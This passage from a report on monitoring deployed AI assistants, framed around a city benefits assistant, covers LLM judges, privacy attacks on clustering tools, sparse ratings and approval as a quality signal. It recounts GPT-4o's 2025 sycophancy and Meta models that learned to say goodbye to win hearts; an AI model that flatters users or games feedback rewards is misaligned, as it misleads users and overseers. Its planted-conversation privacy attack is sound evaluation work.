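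Long conversations are also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. Palta and colleagues found that people wrote more when Copilot's level of expertise matched their own, but seemed more satisfied when it was highly expert, whatever their own level. An operator that aimed for longer conversations might therefore match the assistant's expertise to that of novices and leave them less satisfied.

Policy flags can mark harmless conversations and miss concerning ones. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations, and found a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests, such as help with CVs, questions about network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in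 a cluster about "unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes". The researchers treated Claude's scores as correct, so some of these disagreements may be Claude's mistakes.

These signals are more useful when the operator breaks them down by query type. Suppose the assistant refuses 3% of ordinary questions but 40% of those about the heating grant, because its instructions don't mention the grant. The overall refusal rate rises only from 3% to 5.6%, which might look like normal fluctuation. It also helps to look at sequences, because a harmless explanation is much less likely when a resident gets a refusal, rephrases the question, gets another refusal and leaves.

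Some patterns appear only across many conversations. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes watching for sudden jumps in volume and for near-identical outputs in different contexts, without tracking individual users. The paper presents no data on how well this works, but Clio found coordinated accounts through this kind of similarity.

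### LLM judges of behaviour

Ordinary software can count short sessions, but recognising a refusal or a rephrased question usually takes an LLM judge. The operator gives the judge a conversation, a question and the possible answers, and the judge returns a label. The wording makes a large difference. In *ATLAS*, the same model scored between 0.874 and 0.996 on detecting security and privacy problems, depending on how the researchers set up the task.

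Judges tend to find whatever the operator asks them to find. Anthropic warns that if a question assumes a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small. Claude also exaggerates in its descriptions. It may call a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence", and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic's own prompts contribute to this by encouraging the model to describe harms clearly. Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable", or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged.

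Judges can also favour an option because of its place in the list, so Iscenko and colleagues shuffled the options. When judges rate answers, they may give higher scores to longer ones or to those from their own model family. If the city's assistant and its judge use the same model, both may make the same mistake about the rules on medical costs.

To find out how good each judge is, people need to label some of the same conversations. Tamkin and colleagues did this with 200, half of them random and half flagged as potentially harmful. Claude's scores and the human scores had a rank correlation of 0.84, so they put the conversations in a similar order. A judge that was consistently too harsh could have the same correlation, so this measure is fine for comparing clusters but not for counting violations. The accuracy figures for Clio's clusters don't show whether violations are counted correctly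 either, because Anthropic measured them on topics and didn't validate judgments about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions.

Iscenko and colleagues checked the AI's labels in three ways. They generated synthetic conversations with known categories, compared agreement among raters with and without the AI's ratings, and asked people whether they approved of the AI's labels. The second check is probably the most informative for a city because it shows whether the AI disagrees with people more than they disagree with one another. Approval is a weaker test because people may accept a plausible label they wouldn't have chosen.

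Simple agreement is misleading when problems are rare. If 1% of answers about eligibility are wrong, a judge that approves everything matches the experts' verdicts 99% of the time. The city needs precision and recall, and recall is harder to measure. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 150 of 10,000 conversations, and 60 of them contained a real error. Reviewers can read all 150 and calculate the precision exactly. To estimate recall, they also have to check the 9,850 conversations that the judge passed. Suppose they read 500 of these at random and find two errors. That suggests about 40 missed errors and a recall of 60%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 30% to 93%. Reviewers could narrow the range by reading more of the conversations in which errors are likely, such as questions that depend on several rules, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven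 sampling.

### The dispute over privacy

Aggregation is supposed to let operators learn from conversations without exposing anyone. An analyst at the city would see a cluster called "Ask about deducting medical travel" and its size, but not the woman's message. Tamkin and colleagues had an automated auditor look for private information at each stage of processing 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

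Annamalai and colleagues dispute that this is enough. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations plus synthetic medical ones. Their simulated attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, planted conversations designed to land in the same cluster as the target's, and then read the published descriptions to learn the target's disease. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named a disease for 17 of 100 targets and was right every time. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker named one for 65 and was right in 98% of cases. The attack became harder as the data grew. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it exposed 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one.

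Clio's auditor missed these leaks, flagging none of the 163 clusters that revealed a disease and giving more than half of them the top score for privacy. This is partly because it looks mainly for names, places and other direct identifiers, and often classed an age, a gender and a common illness as general information. Together, these details can be enough for someone who already knows a little about the user to identify them.

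In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to examine the clusters from the 2026 pilot. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. It considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know when conversations would be sampled for a study, and the planted text would have to be randomly selected and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details of a study in advance.

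The city's situation is closer to the experiment's conditions than Anthropic's is. The city has about 1,000 conversations a month and would probably analyse all of them, so an attacker wouldn't have to worry about sampling. But the attacker has to be able to read the results, so the city can avoid most of this risk by keeping its cluster descriptions internal and publishing only counts for broad categories.

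Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* criticises Clio's protections as heuristic and proposes a mathematical guarantee instead. Differential privacy adds randomness so that including or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor, set by a parameter called epsilon. Smaller values give more privacy. Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania, a system of this kind that Kairouz had helped to develop. At an epsilon of 25, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model. The formal guarantee at that setting is almost meaningless, since it allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 72 billion, and the researchers say that such values would probably be inadequate in practice. Even so, Urania covers noticeably fewer topics than Clio. A city with few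 conversations would probably lose more topics, because the noise needed to hide one conversation is larger relative to a small cluster.

Stronger privacy also makes mistakes in the analysis harder to find. Anthropic reports that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. In the pilot, Anthropic removed all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected such an error. The researchers had first tested their questions on public conversations, but those were more casual than real use of Claude, and some questions that worked well in the test later produced misleading categories.

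Removing personal details from a benefits assistant's logs can hide its errors. Whether the woman may deduct her bus fares depends on her age and whether she has a disability. Google's filters remove health information before any analysis, and Clio's summaries should leave out anything that might identify a person. A summary might read "The user asked about deducting travel to medical appointments, and the assistant said this was allowed". That answer is correct for a 70-year-old resident but wrong for her. To check it, a person or a judge needs the original conversation, or at least a record of the facts the rule depends on.

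Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections when it uses the tool to look for misuse. It switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy auditor, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A city could make a similar exception to check accuracy, using clustering for routine reports but letting a few trained caseworkers read a sample of full conversations about eligibility. It would have to tell residents that staff may read what they write, and some might then leave out details the assistant needs.

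## Ratings and inferred satisfaction: how well they measure what users think

Most users never rate an answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns (messages from a user) with a coding assistant used inside Google. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings on fewer than 2% of the answers from Asta, a research assistant run by the Allen Institute for AI. If residents rated 2% of their conversations with the city's assistant, 1,000 conversations a month would produce 20 ratings.

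Ratings may also be less informative than what users do next. Haddad and colleagues found that clicking through to a cited paper was a better predictor of whether someone would use Asta again than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. The city could count clicks on the link to the application form, but the woman who asked about bus fares would count as a success by that measure too.

### Who rates, and how that distorts the average

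Twenty ratings from a random sample could give a rough estimate of user satisfaction, but users choose whether to rate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes ratings as "missing not at random" because whether a user rates an answer depends partly on how good it was.

Suppose the city collects 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down from 1,000 conversations. One third of the ratings are positive, but the share of satisfied residents depends on who clicks:

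| Dissatisfied residents' chance of rating, compared with satisfied residents' | Share of all residents who are satisfied |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 20% |
| The same | 33% |
| 3 times as high | 60% |
| 10 times as high | 83% |

The formula behind the table is

s / (1 − s) = k × U / D

where s is the share of satisfied residents, U and D are the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and k is the ratio in the left-hand column. The city knows U and D but not k, so its ratings are consistent with every row.

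Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite a deployed system where 34% of ratings were positive but the corrected estimate of quality was 83%. The 83% figure comes from an earlier description of their own method, so it isn't independent evidence that the method works.

The assumption that dissatisfied users rate more often may not hold everywhere. Lin and colleagues compared a week of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Microsoft's Bing Copilot with the thanks and complaints in users' messages. The ratings were more positive than the text. Neither measure is necessarily more accurate, but some unhappy users apparently complain to the assistant without clicking the thumbs-down.

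An operator can correct part of the bias by weighting each query type by its share of conversations instead of its share of ratings. Suppose 900 conversations concern long-standing benefits, and residents rate 18 of them, 15 positively. The other 100 concern the new heating grant, and residents rate 20 of those, 4 positively. Half of all ratings are positive. The weighted estimate is higher, at 0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 20%, or 77%, because the grant accounts for more than half of the ratings but only a tenth of the conversations.

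This correction assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied residents who ask about the same benefit are equally likely to rate. Morandi and Viswanathan relax this assumption with a statistical model that also uses rough estimates of how often each group rates. They tested it on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating users who rated selectively. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The model was off by 4 to 13 points with the estimates of response rates, and by 22 to 33 without them. Most of the improvement therefore came from information that the ratings don't contain.

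Morandi and Viswanathan say an operator can get this information from its feedback channel, from how often users click thumbs-up and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. That seems doubtful, because the balance depends on the quality of the answers as well as on who clicks. The city would do better to invite a random sample of residents to rate their conversations and compare the results with the usual thumbs ratings.

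### Sentiment in the next message

Users who don't rate an answer may still react to it in their next message. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) measured how much that message helps software recognise satisfaction. On one dataset, including the message raised accuracy from about 75% to about 95%. On data from a deployed chatbot, whose users didn't have to write feedback after a bad reply, it raised F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) only from 65% to 71%.

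Nam and colleagues applied the idea to everyday work. They randomly chose 372 developers from those who had sent Google's coding assistant more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. These developers had about 6,300 conversations, totalling about 36,000 turns. The researchers treated every message after the first in a conversation as a possible reaction to the previous answer, and used Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort these messages into five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive.

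Developers often paste error messages into the chat, which the model tended to misclassify as complaints. A second prompt therefore separated the developer's words from computer-generated text in each message labelled negative, and the model scored only the developer's words. A benefits assistant would need a similar step for residents who paste in a rejection letter.

To check the labels, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each of three categories, along with the surrounding conversation.

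| Label | Share of all turns | Labels that matched human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | about 7% | 85% |
| Neutral | about 75% | 75% |
| Positive | about 1% | 69% |
| None (first message) | about 17% | – |

The software found a signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the number that had ratings. Its labels matched human judgment in 75% of the sampled cases.

The neutral row matters most for counting dissatisfied users. If a quarter of the neutral labels were wrong, about 6,750 messages contained a reaction the software missed, compared with about 2,900 it labelled positive or negative. Many of the missed reactions may have been mild approval, since the researchers counted a smooth move to the next task as satisfaction. Even so, the 7% labelled negative can't be read as the share of dissatisfied developers.

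Developers had rated about 200 answers, but the software found positive or negative sentiment in the next message for only 32 of them. In those 32 cases, ratings and sentiment agreed more often than chance would explain, with a correlation of roughly 0.5. The other rated answers had no next message or one without clear sentiment, so an operator that collects both signals will mostly find different cases with each.

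Sentiment only weakly predicted whether developers kept using the assistant. The correlation between a developer's average sentiment in one four-week period and their return in the next was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Developers may keep using a frustrating tool because their employer provides it, or stop because a project ends.

Conversations with negative sentiment were also longer, at about 10 turns compared with 4 for neutral ones. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in 378 public conversations about programming. Satisfaction fell as conversations went on and users spent more of their time correcting errors. This is probably partly because people who get what they need leave early.

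The method is less suited to an assistant that people consult once. About a third of the developers' conversations had only one user message, so there was no reaction to score. If the woman clicks the thumbs-up and goes straight to the application form, her conversation will have no reaction to score either.

### Two ways to score a whole conversation

Sentiment is only one sign of satisfaction. A resident who calmly asks the same question three times is probably dissatisfied, although none of the messages sounds angry. SPUR, the 2024 method by Lin and colleagues, has a language model learn such signs from conversations that users have rated. It works in three steps:

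1. GPT-4 reads each rated conversation together with its thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and lists up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these lists, one batch at a time, into a rubric of ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. For Bing Copilot, the signs included gratitude and negative feedback.
3. For each new conversation, GPT-4 decides which signs are present and scores each from 1 to 10 by how much it probably affected the user's satisfaction. Absent signs score 0. The total for dissatisfaction is subtracted from the total for satisfaction.

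If a resident thanks the assistant (+8) and asks a related question (+5) but has to repeat a request (−6), the score is 8 + 5 − 6 = 7 on a scale from −100 to 100.

Lin and colleagues' method, SPUR, learned a rubric from about 400 rated Copilot conversations and used it to predict whether users gave other conversations a thumbs up or thumbs down. Its F1 was 75%, compared with 68% when GPT-4 scored conversations without a rubric. A simple statistical model that used only embeddings reached 73%, so the rubric's main advantage may be that staff can see why a conversation scored badly.

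Rubrics don't transfer well between assistants. The researchers tested Copilot's rubric on three sets of dialogues about bookings and recommendations, and found that learning a new rubric for each set improved F1 by 9% to 21%. The length of text also matters. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) adapted SPUR to single messages in similar dialogues, where its F1 was only 32% to 42%, compared with 57% to 64% for the paper's own method, which was designed for single messages.

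In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 detected satisfaction with 92% accuracy using signs like SPUR's, but its precision and recall were both about 73%. Accuracy was higher mainly because few cases showed satisfaction (about 15%, judging by these figures).

SPUR also inherits the bias in ratings, because it learns only from conversations that users chose to rate. If users who never rate conversations express themselves differently, SPUR may misjudge their satisfaction, and testing it on other rated conversations won't reveal those errors.

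Alibaba's BoRP uses experts' scores instead of thumbs, and its language model doesn't write a verdict. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, calculate the score from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. The procedure has five steps:

1. Software searches unlabelled conversations for extreme cases. A larger model compares the apparently best and worst ones and drafts a rubric from 1 to 5, which staff then edit.
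2. Experts use the rubric to score 700 sessions.
3. The software gives a model each session and the rubric twice, once followed by the score 5 and once by the score 1. It takes the hidden state at the last token each time and subtracts one from the other.
4. A regression learns how the resulting vectors relate to the experts' scores.
5. For a new session, the software computes the same vector and the regression converts it into a score.

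The difference vector in step 3 is

v = h(session, 5) − h(session, 1)

where h is the hidden state, 5,120 numbers long for the larger of the two main models tested. Both inputs contain the same conversation, so its topic and wording should largely cancel out. What remains reflects how the model responds to pairing this conversation with a high score rather than a low one.

With 5,120 numbers and only 700 examples, an ordinary regression could fit the examples perfectly and still fail on new sessions. BoRP reduces the vectors to the five directions that vary most closely with the experts' scores. When the researchers instead used the directions with the most overall variation, agreement with the experts fell from 0.80 to 0.55, probably because much of that variation reflected differences in topic.

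Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Large disagreements lower alpha more than small ones. The table compares BoRP with models that write their scores. "14B" and "8B" are model sizes in billions of weights.

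| Method | Agreement with experts | Cost per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| BoRP, 14B model | 0.80 | not reported |
| BoRP, 8B model | 0.73 | about $4 |
| Qwen3-Max, a large model used as a judge | 0.73 | $124 |
| Qwen3-14B used as a judge | 0.62 | $28 |

BoRP's highest agreement came from a different version than the one that costs $4. The $4 version only matches the large judge, though at about a thirtieth of the price. The $4 covers only computing, and a city would first have to pay experts to score several hundred sessions.

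BoRP needs access to a model's hidden states, which companies that rent out models generally don't provide. The city could still score conversations with a smaller open model on its own server, since the scoring model doesn't have to be the one that answers residents.

### Predicting what users themselves reported

An expert who reads a conversation may not know how the user felt. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. They tested whether software could identify these answers from the user's next message. The English data contained 107 conversations and 824 user messages, 17.8% of which followed a dissatisfying answer.

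They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. The software gives each message a score, and the operator flags every message above some threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more real cases, which raises recall, but it also adds false alarms, which usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall.

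Suppose two of ten messages follow a dissatisfying answer, and the software ranks them first and fifth. Flagging only the top message gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Finding both means flagging five messages, which lowers precision to 40%. The average of the two precisions is 70%. A perfect ranking would score 100%, and a random ranking of a large dataset would score about the same as the share of real cases in it, which was 17.8% in Saito and colleagues' data.

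Their best result was about 33%, nearly twice the random score but still low. At a typical level of recall, two out of three flagged messages would be false alarms. GPT-5.1 reached only about 26%, although the measure may understate its ability because the model gave yes-or-no answers, which couldn't rank the messages finely.

The user's message added surprisingly little. The best model, a small one trained on this data, scored 33% with the current and previous user messages and 32% with only the assistant's answer. With so little data, a one-point difference could easily be chance.

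Some messages from dissatisfied users look ordinary. One user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick, got them, and then wrote "5 more". The user had marked the list as dissatisfying, but someone who liked it could just as well have written the same message. The researchers found very similar messages that followed a dissatisfying answer in some cases but not in others.

They also had to leave out cases where the conversation ended right after a dissatisfying answer, because there was no next message to analyse. This affected 50 of the 157 English conversations. A city that relied on residents' reactions would miss similar cases, perhaps more of them, because a resident who gives up on the assistant can phone the benefits office instead.

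The signs of dissatisfaction may differ between languages too. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one helped some methods in English but not in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. The tests in those three languages had only 6 to 26 conversations each, so the difference may not be real. Still, a city whose residents write in several languages should check its satisfaction scores separately in each.

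### Why experts' scores are easier to predict

BoRP's 0.80 and Saito and colleagues' 33% are on different scales and measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. BoRP predicts the score an expert would give after reading the conversation. The rubric bases that score on visible reactions, with strong praise earning a 5, a related follow-up question a 4, a correction or repeated question a 2 and an insult a 1. This probably helps explain why the experts agreed so closely, with an alpha above 0.90. Saito and colleagues tried to predict a judgment that users often didn't express.

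"5 more" might well get a 4 under Alibaba's rubric, which counts a series of similar requests as a sign of acceptance. If the experts gave it a 4, the same score from BoRP would count as correct, even though the user was dissatisfied.

The datasets differ in other ways that could explain the gap. BoRP scored whole sessions and learned from 700 of them, while Saito and colleagues classified single messages from 107 conversations and set some of those messages aside for testing. Alibaba's data was Chinese and came from a different assistant.

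The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these differences. It contains 8,060 answers from Chinese conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill, each rated from 1 to 5 by the person who asked for it, with 115 people in total. If small samples were the main problem for Saito and colleagues, users' ratings should be easier to predict in this benchmark.

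The users' ratings were still hard to predict. On a test set of 6,474 answers from 90 people, general-purpose LLM judges had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the ratings, and a judge modelled on SPUR was at the bottom of that range. The Qwen3-14B judge in Alibaba's study had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' scores. The gap may be partly because Wang and colleagues used a smaller model, and partly because 84% of the users' ratings were a 4 or 5, which left little variation to predict.

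The judge's predictions improved when Wang and colleagues gave it a summary of each user's earlier ratings, including what had separated a 3 from a 4 for that user, and then adjusted its scores to the user's usual range. The correlation rose to 0.36, and to about 0.42 with a stronger model on a subset of 20 people. Copying the user's rating of a similar earlier answer gave 0.33, so much of the improvement may come from knowing whether someone is a strict or generous rater. The city can't learn this about a resident who uses the assistant only once.

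This benchmark is an imperfect way to explain the conflict because the judges were given the conversation only up to the answer, without the user's next message, which BoRP's rubric depends on. Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 584 complete sessions that users had rated as a whole. The correlation with users' ratings was 0.16 for a simple prompt and 0.28 for the best method, so the ratings were still difficult to predict when the judge had any reactions from during the session.

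The evidence therefore supports the explanation that experts' scores are easier to predict than users' because they depend on what is visible in the text, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to this. To find out, researchers would need to train BoRP separately on users' and experts' scores for the same sessions.

### Finding cases, comparing versions and estimating a level

These signals are most reliable for finding conversations to read, because a reviewer can check each one and discard false alarms. Nam and colleagues recommend sentiment mainly for this purpose. About 85% of the messages labelled negative in their sample expressed dissatisfaction, so reviewers would waste little time. Conversations with thumbs-down ratings are also worth reading, since most of them are not the ones that sentiment flags. Neither signal identifies users who leave silently or believe a wrong answer,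 so the city should also have caseworkers read a random sample of conversations.

The number of scored conversations matters more when comparing two versions of an assistant. If the city splits 1,000 conversations evenly between two versions and residents rate 2% of them, each version gets about ten ratings, and the difference between the versions' scores would have a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. Labelling all 1,000 conversations as satisfied or dissatisfied would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

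But errors in the labels make real differences look smaller. If the software correctly identifies 80% of satisfied residents and 80% of dissatisfied ones, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6 points, which the city could barely distinguish from chance. Detailed scores can help because they preserve differences that a yes-or-no label discards. Sun and colleagues report that using BoRP's scores in Alibaba's A/B tests reduced the variance of the results by a further 4.5%, so a test needs about 4.5% fewer users for the same precision.

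Biased scores can still give a fair comparison of two versions if the bias is the same for both, but it may differ. If the new version ends every answer with "Did this help?", more residents will write "yes, thanks", and its scores will rise even if residents are no more satisfied. A more flattering version could also score higher, as OpenAI found with its 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Estimating what share of all users are satisfied is the hardest of the three tasks, because the bias no longer cancels out. The city should ask a random sample of residents at the end of their conversations and report how many answered. If it asks 100 residents and 24 of the 30 who reply are satisfied, the rate among those who replied is 80%. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 70 were satisfied, to 94%, if all of them were. Following up with some of the residents who didn't answer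 would narrow that range more reliably than collecting thousands more voluntary ratings.

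## Tests of user approval as a guide to quality

Even accurately measured approval can mislead an operator. Suppose 1,000 residents ask the city's assistant whether they qualify for a benefit, and 400 of them don't. The current version answers everyone correctly. Residents can't check the answers, so they react to whether the news is good. 90% approve of a "yes" and 50% approve of a "no", which gives 540 + 200 approvals, or 74%. A new version wrongly tells 100 of the 400 that they qualify. Approval rises to 78% because 700 residents now hear "yes", while accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

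An A/B test would measure this increase correctly, and residents would prefer the new version. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on such a test when it released a version of ChatGPT that it withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This tendency to agree with or flatter users too much is called sycophancy.

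OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Because the changes were combined, the episode doesn't show what effect the ratings would have had alone.

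Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model to judge its behaviour, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test results. It released the model because of those results, and later called this "the wrong call".

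According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that the favourite version in the A/B tests, known internally as HH, did well because users came back more often, but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic. OpenAI, however, wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the company trusted users' reactions over its testers' judgment.

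OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the quickest way to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. User feedback may therefore have helped to expose the problem as well as to cause it.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations and said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good.

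### What people approve of

The GPT-4o episode can't show how much people prefer sycophantic answers, because several things changed at once. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this preference with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic model and others to a model that was willing to disagree.

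Participants who used the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In the study's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated its answers about 9% higher for quality. The model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so it was not unusually sycophantic.

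These were single conversations about personal conflicts, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not what they did. A benefits assistant's answers are easier to check because its operator can look up the right answer in the rules, which usually don't exist for a quarrel with a friend.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied user approval in real conversations with Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over a personal decision that depends on their values. Severe potential was rare. In about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found it in about 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions.

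To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it can't be explained just by users rating more generously on topics such as relationships.

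When a conversation contained signs that the user had already acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had drafted, the rate of thumbs-up ratings fell below average. Many of those who had sent messages expressed regret. But users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-up than average. The woman who asked about bus fares also believes something false, and she won't find out until the benefits office rejects her application.

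The city could therefore ask residents to rate the assistant again after the benefits office has decided on their applications. This would reach the woman, but not residents whom the assistant had wrongly told not to apply.

In the study, people chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The study shows that thumbs-up ratings don't reliably reveal these problems, but because of these limits it doesn't show that the problems caused the higher ratings.

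### Feedback as an alarm

Complaints are more useful than praise for finding faults. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Conversation logs offer some support for this. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. Those in WildChat came from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, and those in LMSYS came from people who were mostly trying out and comparing models. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first.

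In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, with users rephrasing their request, pointing out a mistake, or asking for something the answer had left out. Few of these complaints were about refusals. In a larger sample labelled by software, refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as before other messages. Most complaints therefore seem to concern the content of an answer, which the operator can check.

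Praise was rare and sometimes followed a bad response. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Many of the LMSYS examples were attempts at jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its rules. An operator could look for such cases by searching for praise in conversations that its policy classifier has flagged.

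Users also notice problems that no test covers, as the GOV.UK Chat pilots showed. If residents complain that the city's assistant can't answer questions about the new heating grant, the city can act before anyone has written a test question on the subject.

Complaints can reveal faults even if the users who complain aren't representative. If one resident reports a wrong answer from a city's assistant and a caseworker confirms the error, the city has found a fault. But a lack of complaints doesn't show that the answers are right.

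### Feedback as a release criterion

Meta has shown that user approval can be predicted quite well. Users of its assistant can attach a heart to an answer, and they do this for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then used it to score ten versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests.

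An operator with this much data can train a model to estimate, before a release, whether users will like a new version. A city whose assistant gives 1,000 answers a month would get about one heart, which is too little data to train such a model.

The correlation shows that the scores predict hearts, but not that hearts reflect quality. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but activity also measures how much people liked the assistant. The model also gave low scores to some correct refusals. The researchers recommend using the model to decide on releases only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone.

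Using approval only as a veto, to block any version that lowers it, can still keep errors in place. Suppose the city had already released the version that wrongly tells 100 residents they qualify. Correcting it would reduce approval from 78% to 74%, so the veto would block the correction.

The city could avoid both mistakes by having caseworkers grade a random sample of answers from each version, without knowing which version produced them. With 200 answers from each, a fall in accuracy from 100% to 90% would be easy to distinguish from chance. If the versions are equally accurate, approval is a reasonable way to choose between them, since one may be clearer or faster.

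Comparing approval separately for each kind of answer would also help. If residents who were correctly told "no" are happier with the new version, it probably explains the rules better. If approval rises only because more residents are told "yes", the city should first check whether those residents qualify.

### Feedback as a training reward

Using feedback as a reward is riskier, because training changes the model in whatever way raises the score. A city that rents its model may not be able to retrain it, but the city creates a similar incentive if it keeps rewriting the system prompt until the share of thumbs-up ratings rises.

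Han and colleagues tested this with real users. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least one million prompts in the A/B test.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
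| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million answers. The 9.7% increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The last column is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it was supposed to measure. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The models trained on hearts therefore said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing.

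This experiment isolates the effect of feedback, which wasn't possible in the GPT-4o episode. It also illustrates OpenAI's explanation that new signals can weaken an existing one. At the highest weight on hearts, helpfulness made up 54% of the total weight instead of 70%. The helpfulness score came from another model, trained on the preferences of paid annotators, so the 16% fall in that score doesn't mean that 16% fewer users got the help they needed.

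#### When feedback is the only reward

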